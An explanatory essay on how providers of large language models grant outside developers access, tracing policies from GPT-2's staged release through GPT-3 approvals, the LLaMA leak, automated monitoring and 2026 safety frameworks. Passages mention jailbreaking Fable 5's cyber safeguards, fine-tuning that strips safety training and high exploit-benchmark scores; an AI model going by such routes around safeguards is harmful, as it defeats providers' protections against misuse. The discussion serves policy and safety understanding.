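# Access Policies for Releasing Large Language Models to External Developers

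## What does it mean to give an outside developer access to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Training a leading model takes more computing power and money than most organisations have, so most developers who build software on language models use one that another organisation trained. That organisation is the model's provider. Its access policy sets out which outsiders may use the model, in what form and on what terms. Some providers publish a model for anyone to download, others keep their strongest models in-house, and many sell the use of a model that stays on computers they control.

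### The parties and the path of a request

If a company uses a language model to build an app that helps people learn Spanish, the company is the outside developer and the person who types a question into the app is the end user. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, calls the outside developer the operator. The developer may get access directly from the provider or through a cloud company, which runs several providers' models on its own machines and sells the use of them. An intermediary, such as a gateway or model router, can also pass requests on to providers.

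The app contains no model, so when the end user asks about the subjunctive, it sends the question to the outside developer's server. The server adds instructions (answer only questions about Spanish, keep it short) and sends everything to the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. The request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the outside developer's account. OpenAI, the provider of the GPT models, also recommends including a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user that conceals the person's name and email address. Automated classifiers sort requests by risk. OpenAI may hold back the reply to a suspect user while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the user sees no text. Otherwise, the model's answer returns through the outside developer's server to the end user's screen. By default, OpenAI keeps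 a log of the exchange for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it does not train on the content unless the customer opts in.

The end-user identifier matters because the provider deals with the outside developer and may know nothing about the end user. If high-risk requests keep coming from one account, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off that organisation's access to the model. If the developer supplies identifiers, OpenAI can block only the end user responsible. Similarly, when OpenAI suspects hacking, it may suspend a single end user if the developer supplies identifiers, or the whole organisation if it doesn't.

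When developers access a model through a cloud company, that company can monitor their use in place of the model's provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each provider's model into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither prompts nor replies. The provider can still set terms. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, most customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models must let AWS keep their prompts and replies for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not share this content with Anthropic. Such terms change quickly. In June 2026, AWS still described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed it to share content with providers. Developers can also reach a model through an intermediary such as Vercel, whose gateway accepts safety identifiers along with requests for an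 OpenAI model. If a gateway dropped these identifiers, the provider might be unable to tell end users apart.

### Forms of access

A chat product gives outside developers the least access. The user gets a text box, and the provider controls everything around it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system, which adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and usage logs to the model. A chat product is a complete system that outsiders can use but can hardly build on. The provider can read the traffic, replace the model overnight or close an account.

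An outside developer with API access supplies its own interface, instructions and data. It can send requests automatically and in bulk, and sell the resulting product. The provider still runs the model, so it can monitor requests, limit their number, add filters and revoke the developer's API key.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, so that it picks up a house style or a specialist task. Through an API, the outside developer uploads the examples, and the provider trains and runs the altered copy. The provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can refuse a job, switch off the result or withdraw the whole service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models that customers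 have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model underneath. Other companies have begun to sell fine-tuning services. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines that lets customers direct the training of open-weight models in a few lines of code while the company manages the hardware.

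Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often need to see inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts their access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including its intermediate values and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Providers have a reason for caution, since evaluators can use those word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Providers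 can log this kind of access and end it, but evaluators keep what they have learned.

A developer who downloads a model's weights can run, alter, copy and share the model without the provider's involvement. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish such models: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run locally, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. The provider can publish a better version or remove the file from a hosting site, but existing copies remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that released weights "cannot be recalled". A provider can also offer the same model in more than one form. When Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026, it put the full weights on the hosting site Hugging Face and also offered fine-tuning on Tinker, as Axios'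 *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Any technical limits the company places on Tinker would not restrict someone who has downloaded the weights.

### The release gradient and structured access

These forms range roughly from closed to open, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides that range into six levels. The first is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the organisation can access. The next four are gradual or staged release, hosted access such as a chat website, API access, and downloadable models. The last is a fully open system, whose training data, code and documentation are released with the weights. More open release lets outsiders audit and study more of the system but leaves the provider with less control.

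This spectrum is a simplification. Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, is a schedule for moving along it rather than a point on it. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a provider can make for hosted, API and downloadable models. A leak can also move a model along the spectrum, as when the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it. Kembery, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) add in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a spectrum may suggest that what people can do with a model grows evenly with openness, but more access may transform one task and make no difference to another.

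In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) focuses more on how a provider can let people use a model without giving it away than on how open the model is. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a provider can offer use of the tool while keeping the file. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through either software or procedures. For example, a provider that wants to prevent medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who intend to diagnose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

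Shevlane argues that publishing most of a model and holding back the dangerous part doesn't work, because no amount of information is both enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried a similar approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't get any text out of it or found a substitute for the code online and had a working chatbot. Published information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A provider that can withdraw access can still change course after releasing a model.

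Fine-tuning is hard to fit into this scheme because its purpose is to let the user modify the model. Shevlane expected providers to vet each modification. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning overrode the safety training even of closed models, sometimes by accident. The provider therefore has to test the altered model as well as check the training examples for harmful content.

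Shevlane also considers the political objection that structured access lets a company with a commercial interest decide who gets what access. Shevlane replies that a free download lets each user use the model but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. This is right about what a download gives users, but it does little for an outside developer whom a provider turns away before any such body exists.

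### Available but hard to use

Both accounts concern what a provider releases. Solaiman and colleagues argue that release determines less about access than people assume, because a model can be available to everyone while most people remain unable to use it. They divide access into three categories. Resourcing covers the machines and money needed to run the model. Technical usability covers the interface, the API, the skill required, and eligibility rules such as age limits and blocked regions. Utility covers how well the model suits the user's purpose, including which languages it handles, whether it reads images, how long a text it accepts, and how well the provider has documented it.

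Developers may be free to download a model but unable to afford the hardware to run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, and anyone could download it. Running it locally, even in compressed form, required at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Hosting companies sold the use of the same model for about $16 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At that price, $200,000 buys 12.5 billion tokens, far more than a small company is likely to need. Most outside developers therefore use even an open-weight model of this size through another company's API, and that company can monitor them and cut them off. Smaller models need less hardware, and some reduced versions of DeepSeek's models could run on a personal computer.

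The two open-weight and two closed models that Solaiman and colleagues compared were similar in usability. All four had a chat interface, an API, some means of fine-tuning and a custom licence. They differed in utility, but in ways that had little to do with openness. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek more than sixty for its v3 model, while only the closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepted images. The framework does not specify how much each variable should count, so it cannot be used to rank releases. It does show that a published model file may benefit few people until someone builds an easy-to-use interface on top of it, which may help many more, including scammers.

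### The four choices in an access policy

Kembery and colleagues describe governing access as deciding which groups get which kinds of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances. A provider writing a policy has to make each of these four choices.

A provider that gives outside developers access to a language model must make four choices. The first is who may use the model, which could be anyone with an account, residents of certain countries, organisations that pass a check, or a few named researchers. The second is what they get, meaning the form of access, the version of the model and the safeguards that stay on. The third is the conditions, such as banned uses, proof of identity, logging, fees and duties to police end users. The fourth is how revocable the access is, which is separate from the other conditions because the provider can correct mistakes in the first three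 choices while access is revocable, but not after it has released the weights.

Because access can be revoked, an outside developer's product may stop working when a model is withdrawn. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. A company that holds the weights can run the same version for as long as it likes.

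### One model under three policies

Suppose a provider has trained a model that is about as large as Llama 3.1 405B, writes fluently and summarises medical records well. The table shows this model under three access policies.

| | Open API | Vetted API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone in a supported region with a payment card | Organisations that pass a check of identity and purpose | Anyone |
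| What | Queries, with all safeguards on | Queries and fine-tuning, with some refusals relaxed | The model itself |
| Conditions | Usage rules, 30-day logs | The same, plus an identifier for every end user | A licence |
| Revocable? | Yes, by user or account | Yes, by user or account | No |
| A hospital | Can build a records tool if it obtains special terms for patient data | Can also tune the model on its own records | Can keep all records in the building, if it can pay for the machines |
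| A student | Can build an app for a few dollars | Probably cannot get in | Can study the model's internals on rented machines |
| A fraudster | Can write scam emails until the provider notices | Must deceive the vetting or steal a key | Can train away the refusals, unobserved |

If a hospital puts patient records in its prompts to an open API, a provider that stores prompts for 30 days is storing those records. OpenAI offers a separate health-data agreement and, for customers it approves, settings that keep their content out of the logs, so in practice a hospital negotiates an exception to the standard policy. If the hospital instead runs the model from downloaded weights, it needs no such approval, but it becomes responsible for the hardware, for security and for catching the model's mistakes.

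Vetting hurts the student most. The student's purpose is harmless, but they have no compliance department or track record to show, so a check designed for organisations can't easily distinguish them from someone hiding a harmful purpose.

If the fraudster is banned from the open API, they may simply open another account and go unnoticed, since a scam email can look much like ordinary business correspondence. Vetting makes access harder to get, but it also makes a stolen key more useful, because a thief who takes the hospital's key gets the hospital's relaxed refusals until somebody revokes it. If the fraudster has the weights, no provider can cut them off. They still need machines to run the model, but they can rent them as easily as the student can.

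## How did access policies change between 2019 and 2025?

In early 2019, AI researchers who wrote about a new language model usually put it online for anyone to download. By 2025, an outside developer in a supported country could open an API account and start using most leading models the same day, but could not download the strongest American ones. In between, providers tried releasing models in stages and having staff approve the people or products that would use them.

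### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines of writing, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people could use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake social media content, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and published a version with less than a tenth as many parameters (the individual numbers in the weights).

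OpenAI called this an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May, it first described the plan as a staged release, in which it would publish a larger version, watch how people used it, and then decide whether to release the next one.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
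| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
| 20 August | 774 million | Partners and other researchers had studied the potential for misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It was barely more convincing than the previous version, and no strong evidence of misuse had appeared |

OpenAI's staff also had reasons beyond the immediate danger, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021 with AI researchers and others in the field. One senior employee remembered colleagues urging the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, because they expected models to improve quickly and publishing habits to change slowly. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote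 that a related design might generate "realistic, long articles" and called this an exciting application. OpenAI's staff expected Google to treat the subject as ordinary good news and wanted to frame the debate first.

To learn about the risks, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online and gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to four university research groups under agreements that restricted their use. OpenAI reported in August that Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a detector in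 real use might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website that checked a million genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". This was weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI could look only for traces on the public internet, and the most convincing fakes would leave the fewest traces. The Cornell results were more useful for deciding when to release the next version. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

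### Was the caution publicity, and did it block research?

Many researchers took the announcement for marketing. Journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could, and one critic pointed out that it beat the previous best model by only a small margin on a standard test of word prediction. Shevlane argues that a provider can hardly avoid this charge, because calling a model dangerous for a new ability also claims credit for that ability. Academics already resented how well company labs promoted their papers. The interviews cannot settle whether the announcement was marketing, since OpenAI's staff had every reason to describe their motives kindly, but the staff did admit that the decision was partly symbolic.

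A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked OpenAI for access to its model to study machine-written disinformation. OpenAI offered remote use of a smaller version of its model, without the weights or control over how the model chose its words. The team decided that this was useless for their purpose and built their own model, Grover, in about two months. Grover specialised in fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also adapted it to detect machine-written news. They did not release the largest version publicly, but sent it to researchers who emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers. Zellers vetted applicants largely by searching for their names on Google.

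Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a full-size model, they put their own version online. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, which wanted researchers to train such models on its processors. Gokaslan thought a more frugal person could do it for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject.

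Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model away from malicious users for about four to seven months. Some of that delay came from other people's restraint. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 trained similar models and followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he would publish his own attempt at the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's policy staff described the risks to him but did not change his mind. He gave up the plan after a safety researcher argued that GPT-2 itself mattered little, but that the habit of respecting another lab's caution might matter a great deal later. A policy that depends on persuading each capable student individually does not last long, and OpenAI had weakened it by turning away researchers who then built copies.

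### GPT-3 and approval before launch

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It did not release the weights for any size of the model. On 11 June, it began to offer the model through an API, its first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the model was too expensive for most small companies to run themselves, and a provider can change the terms of an API when harmful uses come to light, but not after publishing the weights. Both the commercial and the protective reasons favoured an API, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

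GPT-3's cost also protected it from copying. When Shevlane was writing in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an equivalent. The largest model from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped lead, had 20 billion parameters. Leahy had been able to assemble his GPT-2 copy alone from existing parts, but GPT-3 was too big for one processor, and splitting a model across many machines took a team of engineers.

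Access to OpenAI's API began as a private beta, a trial for invited users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the trial as free for two months. By September, the company had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Developers admitted from the waitlist could experiment with the model but needed a second approval before releasing a product to the public. Reviewers asked what the product did, how risky it was, who its end users were and how the developer would deal with misuse.

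OpenAI also asked how open-ended a proposed product was. A developer whose product wrote whatever the end user requested, rather than, for example, shortening school newsletters to five sentences, would in effect be giving GPT-3 to people OpenAI had never approved. OpenAI therefore preferred products with built-in constraints, such as a login for end users, a limit on length or topic, a content filter, or a person who checks the text before it goes out.

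By early 2022, OpenAI's API rules barred products that posted to social media, served political campaigns, produced adult content or advised people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. They also treated medical diagnosis and sorting people by race or religion as risky. Hardly anyone had raised such uses in the debate over GPT-2, although people could probably have tried many of them with that model. Shevlane attributes this to providers paying attention to the risks they can act on. OpenAI could only release or withhold GPT-2, so a detailed list of bad uses would have helped little, whereas an API let it allow one product and refuse another.

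A reviewer sees what a developer plans to do, but actual use may differ. AI Dungeon, an approved adventure game, used GPT-3 to continue stories that players began. Some players were using it to write sexual stories about children, which came to light in April 2021. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI had built a classifier for political propaganda by then, but one of its staff told Shevlane that this kind of misuse had somewhat surprised them.

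OpenAI missed another case. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without API access, persuaded a doctoral student to run his prompts. For two weeks he published about one GPT-3 self-help article a day as if a person had written it, then stopped by choice. One article reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The articles contained nothing objectionable, and OpenAI couldn't see that he was presenting them as human-written, so neither approving the account holder nor scanning the text would have caught the deception.

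### The end of the waitlist and the first shared practices

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the GPT-3 waitlist, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, remained excluded. OpenAI (2021) credited the change to progress with safeguards. It had trained new versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions better, added a more truthful question-answering service and given developers a free content filter. It could also review products before launch and monitor them afterwards.

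A model that follows instructions better is less likely to insult a customer by accident, and a free filter helps developers who want one, but neither does much to stop a spammer. To prevent deliberate misuse, OpenAI still relied on monitoring and its pre-launch review. It published no misuse rates with the announcement, so outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had improved enough to justify wider access. OpenAI admitted that they were not good enough to allow adult content, which it banned because its system could not reliably tell acceptable material from harmful material.

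Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gave more detail on what monitoring had found. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare. It had prepared for political disinformation but found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because it thought propagandists would want long articles. After trying longer outputs with a few customers, it concluded that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater danger. The hundreds of cases include only the misuse OpenAI caught, so they don't show how common misuse was, but they suggest that reviewers working from predicted harms had been asking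 about the wrong ones.

In June 2022, OpenAI joined two other API providers, AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere, in publishing a common set of recommendations. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), the three companies asked providers to do the following:

- publish rules against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and forbid high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics;
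- enforce the rules with tools such as rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of products before launch;
- test models for harmful behaviour, reduce it through training, and document the weaknesses that remain;
- consult widely, treat the workers who label data with respect, and publish what they learn about misuse.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support for the recommendations, which were voluntary and had no deadlines. No outside body checked who followed them, and each provider decided which enforcement tools to use. The three companies that issued them hoped they would also help providers who published their weights. Much of the advice could, since any provider can test a model and describe its faults, but rate limits, monitoring and approval before launch work only while the provider runs the model itself.

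### Approved downloads: OPT-175B and LLaMA

Meta tried a different kind of approval with OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, which it announced on 3 May 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that paid APIs let people use such models but left full research access to a few rich labs, which made it harder to learn why the models work and how to fix their faults. Zellers had made the same complaint about GPT-2, but Meta had the money to act on it.

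Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters but made researchers apply for a larger one with 66 billion and for the full model. The licence for OPT-175B allowed only noncommercial research, and SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Meta would restrict access to groups such as academics and people affiliated with governments and civil society. Military researchers and anyone working with surveillance or biometric data were ineligible, according to the article *GPT-Free*. Meta AI gave priority to applicants who supplied links to earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked each form for consistency and then sent the successful applicant a download link. (BLOOM, a model of similar size that an international group of researchers released that July, required no such application.)

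Meta used a similar procedure for LLaMA in February 2023, approving researchers case by case. This time, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, the files leaked soon after applications opened, when a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to all four versions, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly and that someone used Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub to ask the company to add the link.

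Careful screening could not have prevented a leak for long, because every approved applicant received a complete copy and any one of them could leak it. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, whether deliberately, through carelessness or because their computer is hacked. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* recipients leaks them is 1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 10% for 100 recipients and about 63% for 1,000. Better vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but a programme that aims to spread access keeps adding recipients, which raises the overall risk.

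An API provider that approves the wrong person can close that person's account. Meta let approved applicants download LLaMA's weights, so a single recipient who leaked them or failed to secure them was enough for Meta to lose control over who had the model. The licence still forbade commercial use after the weights appeared on 4chan, but Meta had no record of the new holders because they had never applied for access.

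The LLaMA leak was more useful because many people could run a LLaMA model at home. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the smallest one take up about 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one powerful gaming card. The weights of OPT-175B take up about 350 gigabytes, which requires several specialised processors, so few people could have done much with a leaked copy at home.

In June 2023, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. They contrasted Meta's approach with that of companies that had centralised access. The following month, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that also allowed most commercial uses, and no longer tried to restrict the weights to researchers.

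### Open sign-up and automated monitoring

API providers later dropped most of their own case-by-case approvals. In March 2023, OpenAI made the model behind ChatGPT, the chat product it had launched three months earlier, available through its API at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. In the announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI said that it had stopped reviewing products before launch, a change "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". It also advertised the API by featuring one of the first customers, Snap, which was adding a general-purpose chatbot for subscribers to Snapchat, an app with 750 million monthly users. In 2020, OpenAI's reviewers had been most wary of products like this, which let end users ask for almost anything.

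OpenAI stopped requiring outside developers to get approval before releasing a product to the public. Previously, a staff member had assessed the developer's description of each product. After the change, developers accepted the rules, launched, and heard from OpenAI only if something went wrong. OpenAI also set a 30-day default for keeping API data, which limited how far back it could investigate a suspect account.

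There was a good case for the change. Monitoring covers what people do with a model, including uses that no reviewer thought to ask about, and OpenAI's 2022 list of surprises suggests there were many. It also scales. By March 2021, GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day, far more than any staff could read, and VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications used it. The change also meant that people with small projects, such as students, no longer had to wait for a company to judge whether their work was worthwhile.

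The drawback of monitoring is that enforcement starts only after misuse has begun, so a fraudster whom a reviewer might have questioned can send messages before a classifier detects the misuse. Monitoring is also no better than review at catching someone like Porr, whose text looks innocent. OpenAI claimed that better monitoring made review unnecessary, but it did not publish a comparison of how much misuse each system let through. The claim therefore rests on OpenAI's own judgement, and the company had a strong commercial interest at the time in signing up developers quickly.

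Waitlists disappeared gradually. OpenAI used one for GPT-4 in March 2023 and opened the model to paying API customers in July. By 2025, Anthropic and Google also let outside developers in supported countries sign up on their own. Providers still required some customers to verify their identity before using certain models, and in 2026 they brought back individual vetting for a few of the most dangerous capabilities. For ordinary API use, no one at the provider reviewed a product before it reached users.

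## How does a provider decide whether, when and to whom to release a model?

API providers have largely stopped reviewing what each outside developer plans to build, but they test their own models more heavily before release. In 2026, a provider with a new leading model measures its dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds in a safety framework it wrote itself, and has staff and outsiders try to break the safeguards. It then chooses among general release, a limited preview (a temporary release to a short list of customers), access for vetted users only, and no release. Revenue, computing capacity and competition also affect the choice, but companies publish much less about them.

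### Thresholds and who applies them

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have. A provider can usually still release a model that crosses one, but must show that its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a High model makes attacks much easier to scale up, for example by automating the search for software flaws that attackers can use. A Critical model could write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

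The three companies cover different dangers and attach different duties to them:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research; a separate framework covers cyberattacks | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI |
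| Levels | High and Critical | One threshold per danger, but two for biological and chemical weapons | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some dangers |
| Main duty | Reduce the risk sufficiently before deployment | Publish an analysis of the risk and explain why the benefits justify it | Judge that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, so the choice of recipients can affect how much Google tests a model before releasing it.

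At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At both companies, the people who run the business also decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the safety staff have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

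Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

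### One model, two releases: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The company attributes this decision to a "step-change in autonomous vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is the clearest case that year of a provider confirming that it withheld a finished model from general release on safety grounds.

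On 9 June, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

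Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports the following results with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 (general release) | Mythos Preview (partners only) | Mythos 5 (partners only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Progress towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Turn known Firefox crashes into a working attack | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

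On CyberGym alone, Mythos 5 looks only slightly more dangerous than Opus 4.8, which anyone could use. The Firefox test shows a tenfold difference, because Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely completed an attack. A provider's conclusion about a threshold can therefore depend heavily on which tests it runs. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so the 88.4% success rate does not mean Mythos 5 could break into an ordinary user's browser that often.

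Despite these scores, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human input to complete large-scale operations. The results were strong enough that the company added the new cyber safeguards anyway.

The biological tests were harder to judge. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, biologists working with the model and an AI expert had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams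 are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic said the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It still restricted advanced biology in Fable 5 and planned to give vetted researchers access through a separate programme.

Before release, Anthropic asked the UK's AI Security Institute to attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that worked for single questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic released Fable 5 while this testing was still under way. It expected the safeguards to make misuse slow and expensive, but not to stop every skilled attacker.

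The two-way split let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities without waiting for a precise way to separate attackers from defenders. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Outside developers using the API get a refusal by default and must set up any fallback themselves. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate probably varies widely between developers, since security tools would trigger the safeguards far more often than a language-learning app would.

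Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends entirely on the classifiers. They flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before a run was flagged. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models until the end of the month. Anthropic kept the split for version 5.1.

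### Why OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models it announced in June 2026. It rated all three High in cybersecurity and had to determine whether Sol was Critical. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles, so the puzzles could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

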